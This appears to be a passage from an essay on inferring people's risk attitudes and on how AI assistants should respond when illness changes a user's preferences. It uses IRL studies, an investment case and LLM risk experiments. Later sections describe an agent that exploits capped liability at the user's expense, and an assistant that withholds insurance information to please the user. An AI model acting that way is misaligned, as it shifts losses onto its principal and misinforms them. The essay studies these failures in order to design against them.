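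State-dependent utility also makes it hard to distinguish what a person values from what they believe. Suppose a patient is offered small bets on whether she will relapse, and she always treats a dollar paid after a relapse as worth one-eighth of a dollar paid if she stays well. She may think she has a 20% chance of relapse and that money would be worth half as much to her then, since 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 1/8. Or she may put the chance at one in nine and value money equally in both conditions, since (1/9) / (8/9) is also 1/8.

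No small bet on the relapse can show which explanation is right. If her doctors put the chance of relapse at 20%, she is well informed under the first explanation, but under the second she underestimates her danger and may buy too little insurance. An assistant would have to ask her what she thinks the chance is.

### Beliefs in the balloon task

The balloon experiment described earlier has this problem. In *Modeling and Interpreting Real-world Human Risk Decision Making with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 23 students in Beijing each inflated 30 balloons. Every pump added 10 points, and a burst lost all of that balloon's points. The bursting point was equally likely to be any pump from 1 to 128, but the students did not know the odds.

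If a balloon has survived so far, the expected gain from pump number i is

(1290 − 20i) / (129 − i).

This stays positive up to pump 64, so a player who wants the most points should stop there. The students averaged 29 pumps, which the paper interprets as general risk aversion.

Comparing the students' average of 29 pumps with 64 exaggerates the gap, because bursts cut some attempts short. A player who always planned 64 pumps would burst half the balloons and average only about 48. The students burst 26% of their balloons, and both that rate and their average fit a plan to stop at about 33.

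Stopping at 33 pumps is still cautious given the true odds, but two different explanations fit it. A student who knew the odds and had the utility function x^(1 − ρ) would choose the number of pumps k that maximises (128 − k) × k^(1 − ρ), which is 33 if ρ is about 0.65. A risk-neutral student would also stop at 33 if they believed that every balloon burst by pump 66 at the latest.

The method could not tell these students apart. It represented the reward as a weighted sum of 11 features, such as whether the balloon had burst at the same point on the previous trial. An earlier burst matters to a student only as evidence about when the next one will happen, so including it in the reward function treats a belief as a value.

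The group labels are relative. The researchers split the students at the median number of pumps and called the upper half "risk-prone", though that half averaged 39 pumps, also below 48. They fitted one reward function to each group because 30 balloons were too few to fit one for each student.

Telling the students the true odds would have distinguished between the explanations better than giving them more balloons. A risk-neutral student would then pump up to 64 times, while a student with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.65 would still stop at 33.

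### Methods that infer a fixed attitude

Two methods from 2017 let researchers infer a risk attitude from a sequence of choices, instead of assuming that people maximise an average. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, started from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. For an outcome y and a reference point r, the usual value function is

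v(y) = a(y − r)^c if y is above r,
v(y) = −b(r − y)^d otherwise.

If c and d are both below 1, the person is risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses. If b is larger than a, losses count for more than gains of the same size. Ratliff and Mazumdar applied a function of this shape to the difference between what an agent expected and what it got, and adjusted the parameters until the model's choices resembled the observed ones. They demonstrated the method on a small grid world and on a model of ride-sharing passengers that used prices and travel times from a ride-sharing company.

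Circumstances can also change a person's apparent attitude to risk by shifting their reference point. Suppose a gamble offers an even chance of $30 or nothing, and c and d are both 0.88. Someone who compares the outcomes with zero has a certainty equivalent of about $13.60. Someone who had been counting on $30 and compares the outcomes with that amount has a certainty equivalent of about $16.40, because winning $30 feels like breaking even and getting nothing feels like a loss.

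So a person who loses their income could switch from mild caution to mild boldness with no change in a, b, c or d. An observer who still assumed the old reference point would think the curve had changed. The 2020 work on collaborative robots also uses prospect theory to model the human partner, and it has the same problem if the partner's circumstances change between tasks.

Singh and colleagues took the other route in their car-following experiment, through the coherent risk measures introduced in the previous section. Their model assumes that a driver knows how the cars move and what the leader might do, but not how likely each manoeuvre is. The driver considers a set of possible odds, which Singh and colleagues call the risk envelope, and minimises the average cost under the worst of them:

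perceived cost = max over q in the envelope of Σ q(i) × cost(i).

Here i is one of the leader's possible manoeuvres, and q(i) is its probability. Each action a driver takes rules out the envelopes under which another action would have been better.

The health-point game has only two outcomes, so its envelope is a range for the chance of success. Let m be the lowest chance in that range. In the last round, a player who takes a sure 1 over a chance to win 3 has an m below 1/3. If they also refuse a chance to win 5, m is below 1/5, and if they accept a chance to win 10, m is above 1/10. Together, these three choices place m between 0.1 and 0.2. Repeating the choice with a prize of 3 would not narrow m further.

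Such a player may accept that the chance of success is 80% but give great weight to failure, or they may distrust the organisers. Singh and colleagues count it as an advantage that one model covers both cases, and it is an advantage for predicting how closely someone will follow another car. An assistant has more reason to separate them, since it could correct a mistaken belief about the odds but should not try to correct a preference.

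The method can also leave a person's risk attitude largely undetermined. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that for one participant in an earlier version of the driving experiment, the inferred envelope covered almost every possible set of odds, so the researchers had learned almost nothing about that driver's attitude. In the later experiment by Singh and colleagues, the inferred envelope remained very uncertain for one of the leader's manoeuvres, and the model predicted that drivers would react earlier than they did.

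Chen and colleagues attribute much of this to redundant demonstrations, like the repeated question about the prize of 3. Their solution uses the fact that a robot's own actions often create the situations people respond to. Before each step, the algorithm simulates how the person might respond to each available disturbance. It then compares what those responses would reveal with what earlier ones already have, and favours the disturbance that should reveal something new. At one step in their example, it chose among three disturbances with probabilities of 51%, 31% and 17%. Chen and colleagues report faster and less variable learning, with no bias in the final estimate.

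An assistant can learn about a patient's attitude to risk by describing a situation and asking what the person would do. Choosing informative cases matters as much for these questions as it does for a car's manoeuvres. Asking also avoids having to provoke a reaction. Drivers would dislike a car in front that braked unexpectedly to learn how nervous they were, and nobody should stage a financial emergency to learn about a patient.

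All these methods estimate one fixed risk attitude for each person or group. If a person's caution changes during the observations, their choices will look inconsistent, or the estimate will average their earlier and later attitudes.

### One reward and several planning depths

Later work also relaxed the assumption that people plan all the way to the end. As Kim and colleagues recount, Barnes and colleagues (2024) found that a model limited to planning ten steps ahead predicted people's travel routes at least as well as one with no limit. Tian and colleagues (2021) inferred how deeply people reason when they interact with others, but kept the depth constant within each recorded sequence of actions. Kim and colleagues let the depth change from moment to moment in their model, which the previous section introduced as one way to represent a fixed goal.

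In the street-crossing task, participants had 30 seconds to cross several roads. They earned points for moving forward and for finishing early, and lost 100, 500 or 1,000 points for a collision, depending on the colour of the car. The 52 participants made 5,803 attempts. In the highway task, 47 people drove among 35 other cars and earned points at a rate that rose with the square of their speed. Of their 4,089 drives, 72% ended in a crash. Participants had five possible actions in each task, including doing nothing.

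The method has four parts, and Kim and colleagues fitted them separately for each participant:

1. **A shared reward.** A small neural network gives every action in every situation a score. Training raises the scores of actions that the participant took and lowers the scores of actions that only the model's simulated agents took.
2. **A policy for each depth.** Each simulated agent learns to earn the shared reward. For depth h, training adds up the next h rewards explicitly, with each step counting 1% less than the one before, and then relies on a learned estimate of everything later.
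3. **A contest with equal weights.** The reward network tries to distinguish the participant's actions from those of the simulated agents, while the agents try to become indistinguishable. All depths have equal weight at this stage.
4. **A router.** Once the reward and the policies are fixed, another network learns how much weight to give each depth in each situation, so that the mixture makes the participant's actual actions as likely as possible.

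The training order matters because the model matched fewer of the participants' actions when Kim and colleagues trained the router together with everything else. The whole procedure takes up to 75 hours of computing for one person in the crossing task.

Accuracy rose from 0.549 with the standard method to 0.647 in street crossing, and from 0.629 to 0.718 in overtaking, but changing foresight explains only part of these gains. A single fixed depth of foresight reached 0.610 in crossing and 0.654 in overtaking. In one training run for overtaking, the standard method scored 0.624, and a mixture that gave all four depths equal weight everywhere scored 0.688. Adding the router raised this to 0.720. Averaging several imperfect predictors often improves accuracy even when none of them correctly describes how people think, so the router's gain of about 3 percentage points is the best measure of what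 changing the depth adds.

The highway accuracy is also unimpressive, because participants did nothing at 79.4% of the test moments and a program that always predicted "do nothing" would have beaten the model. Street crossing is a fairer test because the most common action made up only 41% of actions.

Both fitted models are badly overconfident. In the crossing task, the model gave the action a person actually took an average probability of about 21%, compared with 20% if all five actions were treated as equally likely. This average is a geometric mean, which falls sharply when the model is confidently wrong. On the highway, the model averaged 22%, compared with about 46% for a program that always gave each action its overall frequency. The standard method averaged about 1% on the highway and practically zero in the crossing task. An assistant that used one of the fitted models would often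 guess the right action, but it should not trust the model's probabilities.

### What changing foresight says about risk

The crossing results suggest that an observer can explain changes in behaviour without assuming that the goal changed. Kim and colleagues examined ten combinations of road position and distance to the nearest car, and the learned reward favoured moving forward over waiting in all of them. People still waited more often than they moved forward in six of the ten, and the model did so in four. The model therefore reproduced part of their caution through planning rather than through its reward.

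The reward was also fairly similar to the one the standard method learned from the same person, with an average correlation of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for the highway. This agreement does not prove that either reward is what the person wanted, because the two methods share many assumptions. Kim and colleagues do not claim to have identified the person's true goal, and they do not apply the learned reward to environments that work differently.

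Inferred depth should also be interpreted cautiously. If the learned estimates of later rewards were perfect, every depth would have the same training target. The policies differ because the estimates are imperfect, and a deeper policy relies less on them. A shift in inferred depth may therefore mean that a participant looked further ahead, or only that a different policy happened to resemble their behaviour in that situation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that acting more randomly near cars could also produce an apparent shift in depth.

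The model has no risk parameter. Its agents maximise an expected sum of rewards, so any dislike of uncertainty has to show up as a larger penalty for dangerous positions, a different planning depth, or noise. On the highway, the shallowest policy crashed in about 87% of simulated drives and the deepest in about 78%, so a short-sighted driver could look reckless without liking risk. The relation was less simple in the crossing task, where the deeper policies waited less near a car and moved backwards or sideways more. Inferring risk attitude from planning depth would therefore require a different rule for each task.

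Kim and colleagues measured risk preference directly, with 30 choices between a sure option and a risky or ambiguous one, but they report no comparison between that measure and the inferred depth. They compared depth with anxiety and impulsiveness instead. More anxious participants varied their depth less when crossing (correlation −0.295, p = 0.033), but the link was no longer significant after accounting for how well they scored (−0.225, p = 0.108).

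A simulation weakens the result further. The researchers simulated participants whose mixture of depths did not change with the situation, fitted the model to their behaviour, and still found a correlation of −0.24 with the real participants' anxiety scores. Differences in people's usual depth could therefore produce the link even if nobody's depth changed with the situation.

Neither task varied a reserve, a prognosis or the length of the game. Time remaining was part of each situation, but participants influenced how much of it they had used. The study is good evidence that limiting foresight can improve a model of hurried choices. It does not show whether illness or a short future changes how far ahead people look or how they feel about risk.

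### An experiment to separate the explanations

The health-point game could provide better evidence if researchers started people at random in different positions, such as one health point with ten rounds left or two health points with two rounds left. In ordinary play, health only falls as rounds pass, so most choices at low health also come late. Random starting positions would help separate the effects of health and remaining time, which the eight-choice points game could not do.

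Suppose a wheel decides whether each risk succeeds. Five positions are enough to distinguish six explanations for why a player does or doesn't choose cautiously. In the fourth and fifth positions, failure doesn't reduce the player's health. The fifth also replaces the wheel with a ten-sided die that the player can inspect.

| Explanation | 1 health point, 10 rounds left | 1 health point, last round | 2 health points, 10 rounds left | 1 health point, last round, no health at stake | The same with a die |
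|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the average score | safe | risky | risky | risky | risky |
| Judges each round with a coefficient of 0.9 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Hates losing health (by more than 7 points) | safe | safe | safe | risky | risky |
| Thinks the wheel succeeds less than a third of the time | safe | safe | safe | safe | risky |
| Has a coefficient of 0.9 only when health is low | safe | safe | risky | safe | safe |
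| Looks at most four rounds ahead | risky | risky | risky | risky | risky |

Five of the six explanations predict the same choice in the first column, so even a thousand choices from that position would reveal very little about which explanation is right. No two rows of the table are identical, so choices across all the columns can distinguish the explanations. Real players will make mistakes, and several explanations may apply to the same person, so researchers should fit the results as proportions rather than look for perfect matches.

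The payoff rule should vary as well. In the last round, a score-maximiser with one health point and a score of 8 gambles if players keep their score when their health reaches zero, but plays safe if they lose it. A player who makes the same choice under both rules may have a strong attitude to risk, or may not have understood the instructions. A short test of the rules would distinguish these cases. Kim and colleagues gave participants in their crossing experiment a ten-question quiz before they began, and went over any wrong answers.

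Next, the experiment should give back a lost health point to a random half of the players who have lost one. Researchers can then compare a restored player with someone who has had two health points all along and has the same number of rounds left. A score-maximiser would play the same way in both positions. If restored players remain more cautious, the loss is still affecting them. They may have concluded that the wheel is worse than they thought, in which case their caution should disappear when the die replaces it. If they refuse the die too, the loss has probably changed their attitude to risk, at least for a while.

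Yes-or-no choices are an inefficient way to measure a shift in risk attitude. If one person makes ten choices in each of two positions, the difference between their two gambling rates has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Hunger shifted gambling by only 3 or 4 points in the human experiments. For a 4-point difference to be twice its standard error, the person would have to make about 1,250 choices in each position. Varying the prize helps because each answer narrows the possible range for the smallest prize the person would accept, and the next offer can be chosen where the uncertainty is greatest. Even so, small shifts will be measurable only in groups, so an assistant should not claim to have detected one in an individual.

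The researchers should also ask people to explain each choice, but only after they have made it, so that the question doesn't influence the choice. They can ask what chance of success the player expected, how many rounds they thought were left, and what would have changed their mind. People sometimes invent reasons for choices they made by habit, but the researchers can check many of the answers. If a player says they would gamble with a spare health point, the researchers can give them one and see whether they do.

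Nobody can assign illness at random outside the laboratory, but ordinary events sometimes come close to one of these tests. For example, an insurer may pay a large bill, which restores the patient's financial reserve without changing their health, or a new scan may lengthen a prognosis before the patient feels any better. If the patient becomes less cautious about money after the insurer pays, the bill was probably part of the reason for their caution, especially if similar patients still waiting for payment show no such change.

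An assistant could start by asking the man who moved his savings into a bank account after surgery how likely he thinks a market crash is, whether he would return to shares if his medical bills were paid, and whether he would have made the same move before he fell ill. Once the bills are paid, the assistant can compare his answer about returning to shares with what he does. Choices he made while healthy would help most, but the assistant can only have those if it recorded them, with his permission, before he needed the operation.

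## When an AI system should follow a person's present risk attitude

A 55-year-old woman with $150,000 in shares and $50,000 in the bank has just learned that she has heart failure. She asks her AI assistant to sell all the shares and put the money in the bank, which she would have called foolish a year ago. Whether the assistant should simply carry out the request depends on why she made it, even though the request is clear and the money is hers.

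Either mistake would be expensive. Suppose bank interest only keeps up with prices, and shares return an average of 4 percentage points a year more. Keeping $150,000 out of shares then costs her about $1,500 on average over three months and about $72,000 over ten years. If she stays invested and the market falls by 30%, she loses $45,000 at a time when she may be unable to earn it back.

### Different reasons for the same request

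Her circumstances may have changed while her attitude to risk has not. If she will be off work for two years and needs $40,000 a year, her bank account is $30,000 short. The assistant could sell $30,000 of her investments, plus a margin for surprises, and leave the rest invested.

If she can never work again, the case for selling is stronger. In the earlier example of an investor with log utility, someone with ten years of pay to come held three times as much of the risky asset as someone with the same savings who had just retired. This woman's pay of $40,000 a year was the same fraction of her savings as in that example. If $150,000 in shares suited her when she expected to work ten more years, about $50,000 suits her now, even though her coefficient of relative risk aversion hasn't changed.

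Or her values may have changed. Perhaps she was investing to buy a house by the sea at 65, and now she would rather spend the next few years without looking at share prices. The assistant should tell her what selling is likely to cost and then sell everything, because the old portfolio served a plan she has given up.

She may also have made a mistake, such as believing that her insurance won't cover an operation when it will. Fear is harder to deal with because it need not involve a false belief, and she may know the odds but be unable to bear them tonight.

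| Source of her caution | What would reveal it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and lost pay | She would stay invested if someone else covered them | Sell enough to cover them, and review if they are paid |
| Changed values | She still wants to sell when the bills are covered and the odds are clear | Sell everything and revise her long-term plan |
| A miscalculation | She changes her mind when she sees the right figures | Correct the figures, then ask again |
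| Fear | She says so, or her answer changes from day to day | Sell part, agree on a date to decide about the rest, and sell it if she insists |

The diagnosis alone is a poor guide to which row applies. Losing a quarter of their grip strength lowered Germans' stated willingness to take risks by only 0.25 points out of 10 on average, so an assistant that assumed a person with heart failure now wants safety would be guessing. Several rows may apply at once.

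### Whose attitude should count

The simplest policy is to follow her present attitude. She is the one who has to live with the worry, and people who fall ill already lose control over much of their lives. Medical ethics offers some support. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) points to accounts of informed consent that distinguish autonomous preferences from those formed under coercion or pathology. An ordinary frightened person who makes an unwise decision about money would normally count as autonomous.

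But her present attitude has several parts. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Tonight the woman wants relief. She also aims to pay for her care, thinks of herself as someone who sticks to a plan, and values her family's security. Selling everything would give her relief and raise more than her care requires, but it would break her commitment to the plan. A defender of the policy would reply that she already weighed these things when she made the request. That is a good reply unless she was wrong about something she was weighing, such as her insurance.

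This is the best argument for following what she would want if she were informed and calm. People usually sell shares to achieve something else. If she would cancel the request on learning that the insurer will pay, she would not think an assistant had helped her by silently carrying it out.

Nobody can observe what she would want if she were informed and calm, so the assistant would be following its own estimate. It could easily mistake its developers' opinions about sensible investing for her wishes. Calm people can also be wrong, since they may underestimate how miserable it is to watch savings fall during treatment. The assistant can give her the information and find out what she then wants. It can't make her calm, but it can suggest waiting when a delay would do little harm.

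The system could instead follow her earlier attitude. Her record contains years of choices she made with real money while she was well, and only one message sent on the day of a diagnosis. Most people leave no instructions for a moment like this, but she may have left one, such as "if I ever panic, make me wait a month". That would deserve a lot of weight because she foresaw the situation.

An earlier attitude is easy to confuse with an earlier portfolio. If she can never work again, the attitude she had when healthy would still lead her to sell about $100,000 of the shares. An assistant that kept all $150,000 invested to respect that attitude would be misapplying it. And if her values have changed, it isn't clear why last year's values should override her current ones.

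That leaves asking her and offering steps she can undo. The assistant could sell $30,000 now, which almost every explanation supports, and ask about the rest. How easily she can undo a sale depends on the account. In a pension account where sales are untaxed, she could buy the shares back next month, so the assistant might as well sell everything and set a date for a review. If the sale would realise a $60,000 gain taxed at 15%, it would immediately cost her $9,000 in tax, which she wouldn't recover by buying the shares back.

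However, the wording of a question can change the answer. Kanwal and Tran describe the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they read about survival than when they read about mortality, although the probabilities are identical. "Do you want to protect your savings?" and "Do you want to give up $72,000 of growth?" would push the woman in opposite directions. The assistant should give her both the likely cost of selling and the possible loss from staying. It should ask only once, because repeated questions would wear down someone who is already tired.

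A more serious objection is that asking only postpones the choice between the other policies. Suppose she answers, "I've read the figures, I'm frightened, and I want it sold." The assistant should then sell. Its only remaining reason to refuse would be its guess about what she would want if she were calmer, which is weaker evidence than what she has just written. But if she seems confused by medication, or a relative appears to be dictating her messages, the assistant should hold off and contact someone she has chosen for the purpose.

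### Preferences as a moving target

Alignment research helps less with this than one might expect. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on value alignment and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. It also points out that current methods of fine-tuning language models treat those preferences as static. The sample was drawn from papers that cite four well-known works, three of them about learning from human feedback, so it probably overstates how much the field as a whole relies on preferences.

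*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that no assistant with broad responsibilities should take people's preferences as its target, because preferences change over time and conflict across contexts. Such an assistant should instead meet a standard for good assistants that the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A tool with a narrow job only has to meet the standards for that job. A share-dealing app could reasonably just check the woman's identity, show her the price and sell her shares. A general assistant that also holds her insurance policy ought to mention that the policy covers the operation.

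People can often agree on how an assistant should advise a sick person even when they disagree about how much risk that person should take. They might all accept, for example, that the assistant must correct factual errors, state the downsides and stop arguing after a clear answer. So this approach may do more than rename the problem, even though two competent human advisers could disagree about whether to sell first or ask first.

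Kanwal and Tran want alignment to cover how an assistant influences the development of a person's preferences. They ask that the person's values remain coherent, reflectively endorsed, grounded in good information, protected from manipulation and empowering under uncertainty. This influence carries a danger that can't be seen in a single decision. An assistant that sold instantly on every bad day could, over the years, teach the woman to handle all anxiety by selling, and one that kept nudging her back towards shares could change her just as much.

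Their criteria can conflict, because a delay would be more coherent with her earlier plans, but doing as she asks would empower her more. An assistant that looks after how her preferences develop would also have more power over her than one that only carries out instructions, which is a reason to apply the criteria mainly as limits on the assistant.

### Calibrating an agent to its user

Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two ways to give an AI agent a suitable risk attitude in three papers for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, produced with funding from OpenAI. Under the Proxy model, the agent represents its user and reproduces that user's attitude. Under the Off-the-Shelf Tool model, developers offer several agents with fixed or tightly limited attitudes, and users pick one, as investors pick a "cautious" or "balanced" fund.

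A proxy has to learn the person's risk attitude from data. In Clatterbuck and colleagues' account, imitation learning uses a person's actual choices, prompting uses what people say about themselves, and preference modelling uses ratings of options such as lotteries. After reviewing the behavioural economics, they conclude that actual behaviour is a more valid indicator than hypothetical choices, and that track records and self-reports about risk in general are more reliable than choices between lotteries. Because the best data are coarse, they predict, but haven't tested, that matching people to predefined classes of risk attitude may work better than learning each person's attitude from scratch.

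A recent illness makes the ranking hard to apply. The woman's track record is excellent evidence of her attitude to risk before the diagnosis, but it may not reflect her attitude now. A self-report is current, but it mixes her attitude with her situation. Lotteries with stated odds would separate the two better, but Clatterbuck and colleagues trust that method least.

One advantage of coarse classes is that small changes in risk attitude rarely move a person between them. If a developer divided the 0–10 scale into five equal classes, a drop of 0.25 points would move only about one person in eight into a lower class. The assistant would therefore ignore most of the average effect of a health shock, which is too small to detect in one person anyway. It could keep the woman in her old class unless she says that she now feels differently about risk itself, and ask separately about her pay, bills,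 insurance and prognosis. Those answers would change its recommendation at once.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also argue that developers have a stake in the choice, because an agent with a reckless attitude can expose them to legal, reputational and moral liability. That is a fair reason to limit the boldest attitudes on offer, but the same concern could make advice too cautious. After a crash, a developer would hear from users whose assistants had left them in shares, but few people complain about growth they missed. The least risky policy for the developer may therefore be to approve every move to safety, including those that cost users $72,000.

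### When the agent's own limits change the risks it takes

An assistant could understand the woman perfectly and still take the wrong risks with her money. Jarne Ornia and colleagues examine two causes. The agent may bear less of a loss than the person it acts for, and it may plan for a shorter period.

Suppose the woman gives the assistant a $4,000 trading account that can borrow, and the assistant's developers don't count losses beyond that $4,000 in its score. As in the earlier coin flip with capped losses, a bet with an even chance of gaining or losing $10,000 would add an average of $3,000 to the assistant's score. The woman's average gain would be zero, because a loss would empty the account and leave her owing $6,000.

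The same conflict arises in the earlier example of the assistant that tries to keep a user satisfied. When satisfaction is at 10 and one answer remains, the assistant prefers the very detailed answer, while someone who had to bear the full consequences would want the moderate one.

Increasing the penalty for the worst outcome has no effect in this model, because the agent can lose only the 10 that it has. If the designers raise the penalty for a very dissatisfied user from 100 to 1,000, the very detailed answer is still worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9.

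Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a bonus can work if some action shares no possible outcomes with the harmful one. Asking vaguely for more detail always leaves the user neutral, which the very detailed answer never does, so a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral user makes the agent ask the vague question. But the vague question is worth only 1 to the principal, while the moderate answer is worth 7. A bonus for satisfied users would make matters worse, because the very detailed answer satisfies them slightly more often than the moderate one.

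The paper also claims, too strongly, that without such a separate action, no change to the rewards can guarantee that the agent avoids the worst outcome. Only the moderate answer can leave the user mildly dissatisfied, so adding more than 20 to the reward for that outcome would make the agent choose that answer. However, this change would reward the agent for leaving users dissatisfied.

Penalties fail only if the agent cannot lose more than its budget. This limit is an assumption of the model, and a training process could remove it by deducting all 1,000 points after the conversation ends. The agent would then have a reason to avoid the very detailed answer. For the trading account, developers should therefore keep scoring after the balance reaches zero and include whatever the woman owes.

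A mismatch in horizons can do similar damage. An agent may plan for a shorter period than its principal, either by design or because longer plans take too much computing. A longer horizon favours the safer option. Jarne Ornia and colleagues roughly estimate that the number of extra rounds needed before the agent switches to the safer option is inversely proportional to that option's survival advantage.

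Planning too few rounds ahead lowers earnings in the health-point game. With one health point and ten rounds to play, an agent that never looks more than four rounds ahead gambles every time and earns 10.7 points on average, while the best plan earns 13.1. A savings assistant has the same problem if developers assess it every quarter but its user needs the money for ten years.

Lengthening the horizon is sometimes a mistake, though. An agent that always planned as if ten rounds remained would play safe for someone with only three left, and earn 3 points instead of 5.9. If the woman's illness has shortened her life, an assistant that still planned for a long retirement could preserve money that she would rather spend. The assistant needs to know her current horizon, which the diagnosis may have changed more than anything else in her file.

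An assistant that has little of the person's goodwill left and a long relationship ahead may also protect the relationship even when that makes it less useful. In this case, it might cheerfully sell the shares and not mention insurance.

### A small test on language models

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested whether language models' choices reflect limited liability. They gave each model $1 and the choice from their earlier coin-flip example, between a sure $1 (a silver coin) and a flip for $10 (a gold one). The best first choice is gold with three rounds and silver with ten. In the three-round game, choosing gold first leads to an expected final balance of $6.88, against $6.50 for silver.

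All five models chose silver in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold when the prompt allowed them plenty of time and silver when it told them to answer quickly. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose silver. More computation seems to have made the models better at exploiting a loss that somebody else might have to cover.

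The researchers don't claim statistical significance, and the paper includes only one answer per model and condition. Those answers also contain errors. In the three-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro limited its losses to the money it had, but in the ten-round game it counted the full $10 loss and reached the right choice by the wrong calculation. It is also debatable whether choosing silver in the short game was a mistake. A model that treated the $10 as a real debt would choose silver, and a principal who had to pay that debt would want it to.

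### The risk attitudes that language models already have

A language model may bring a risk attitude of its own to a user's decision. (Forethought's proposal to make AI systems cautious about their own resources, mentioned at the start, is a separate matter.)

In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone through wind, assigning urgency to patients and dividing up an investment portfolio. Each participant first rated how risky the situation was and then chose what to do. This distinguishes a model that takes a risk because it rates the risk as low from one that rates it as high and takes it anyway.

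Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. With Grok 4 included, the correlation between the drone ranking and the others was only 0.33 and not significant, so the evidence for a general trait comes from five models. The models also differed from one another less than people did. If an assistant used its own risk attitude whenever it didn't know the user's, many users would get much the same level of risk.

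Instructions can shift a model's risk attitude, but not by a controlled amount. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) gave small open models a 13-question test of financial risk tolerance, on which higher scores mean more risk-taking. The basic version of Llama 3.1 scored 27.8 with a neutral prompt, 21.4 with a cautious one and 31.2 with an aggressive one. The version trained to follow instructions had a similar neutral score, 25.6, but ranged from 14.7 to 42.2. An assistant built on a model like this might become much more cautious than the woman intended when she says "I'm more careful now."

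Wang and colleagues then fitted utility functions to each model's lottery choices. The best function predicted 94% of choices for the instruction-trained Llama but only 60% for a reasoning model of the same size, so a fitted coefficient may not mean much for some models. Further training on choices generated from a chosen utility function controlled risk attitudes more stably than prompts or worked examples did. Developers are unlikely to retrain a model every time a user gets a diagnosis, which is another practical reason for using a few ready-made classes.

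Asking a model to imitate the user also has problems. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) gave two small models 400 invented people aged 20 to 60. One model, Llama 3, classified 54% of those in their twenties and 72% of those in their fifties as risk-averse. This increase is realistic, because the German estimates of the effect of age imply a rise from 54% to between about 66% and 79%.

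The same model classified 24.5% of men and 94.5% of women as risk-averse, which is unrealistic. In the German panel, the average difference in risk tolerance between men and women was a little under half a standard deviation. With a difference that size, if 24.5% of men fell below a given threshold for risk tolerance, we would expect about 41% of women to fall below it. The model got the direction of the difference right but greatly exaggerated its size. It might also exaggerate the effect of illness and classify every sick user as risk-averse.

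When Liu and colleagues asked the models for certainty equivalents instead of labels, the differences between groups disappeared. They report that further training improved performance on this harder task. But the training labels came from the same kind of classification that had put nearly all women in one category, so the training may have taught the models to apply a stereotype more consistently.

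Goals can change a model's risk-taking more than descriptions of people do. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), six models played an investment game in which they could leave at any time or choose among three gambles that all lost money on average. The models went bankrupt in about 19% of games with a plain prompt and about 36% when the prompt encouraged them to set their own profit goal. Telling them to maximise their reward made no difference.

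The goal could explain part of this boldness. In a losing game, highly variable bets offer the best chance of reaching a high target, and the models with goals chose the most variable gamble more often (38–42% of the time, up from 26–32%). But a fixed target gives a player a reason to stop, and these models raised theirs during play in almost half of the games, compared with 11–17% without the goal prompt.

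In a slot-machine game, bankruptcy depended heavily on whether a model could change its bet after a loss. Llama 3.1 went bankrupt in 2% of games with a fixed $70 bet, in 5% when it chose one bet at the start, and in 85% when it could choose again every round. All the models tested are small by current standards, so the rates may not apply to newer ones. Still, someone who asks an assistant to "set a goal and win back what I've lost" should probably also fix the amount at risk so the assistant can't revise it after each bad week.

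None of these four studies varied a user's health or the time the user had left. Researchers could do so by giving a model the woman's request and changing one fact at a time: whether her employer will keep paying her, whether the insurer covers the operation, whether she has two years to live or twenty, and whether she has already seen the figures. A good assistant would sell different amounts depending on these facts, and in some cases would ask questions. If it sold everything in every case, it would be responding only to the mention of her illness.
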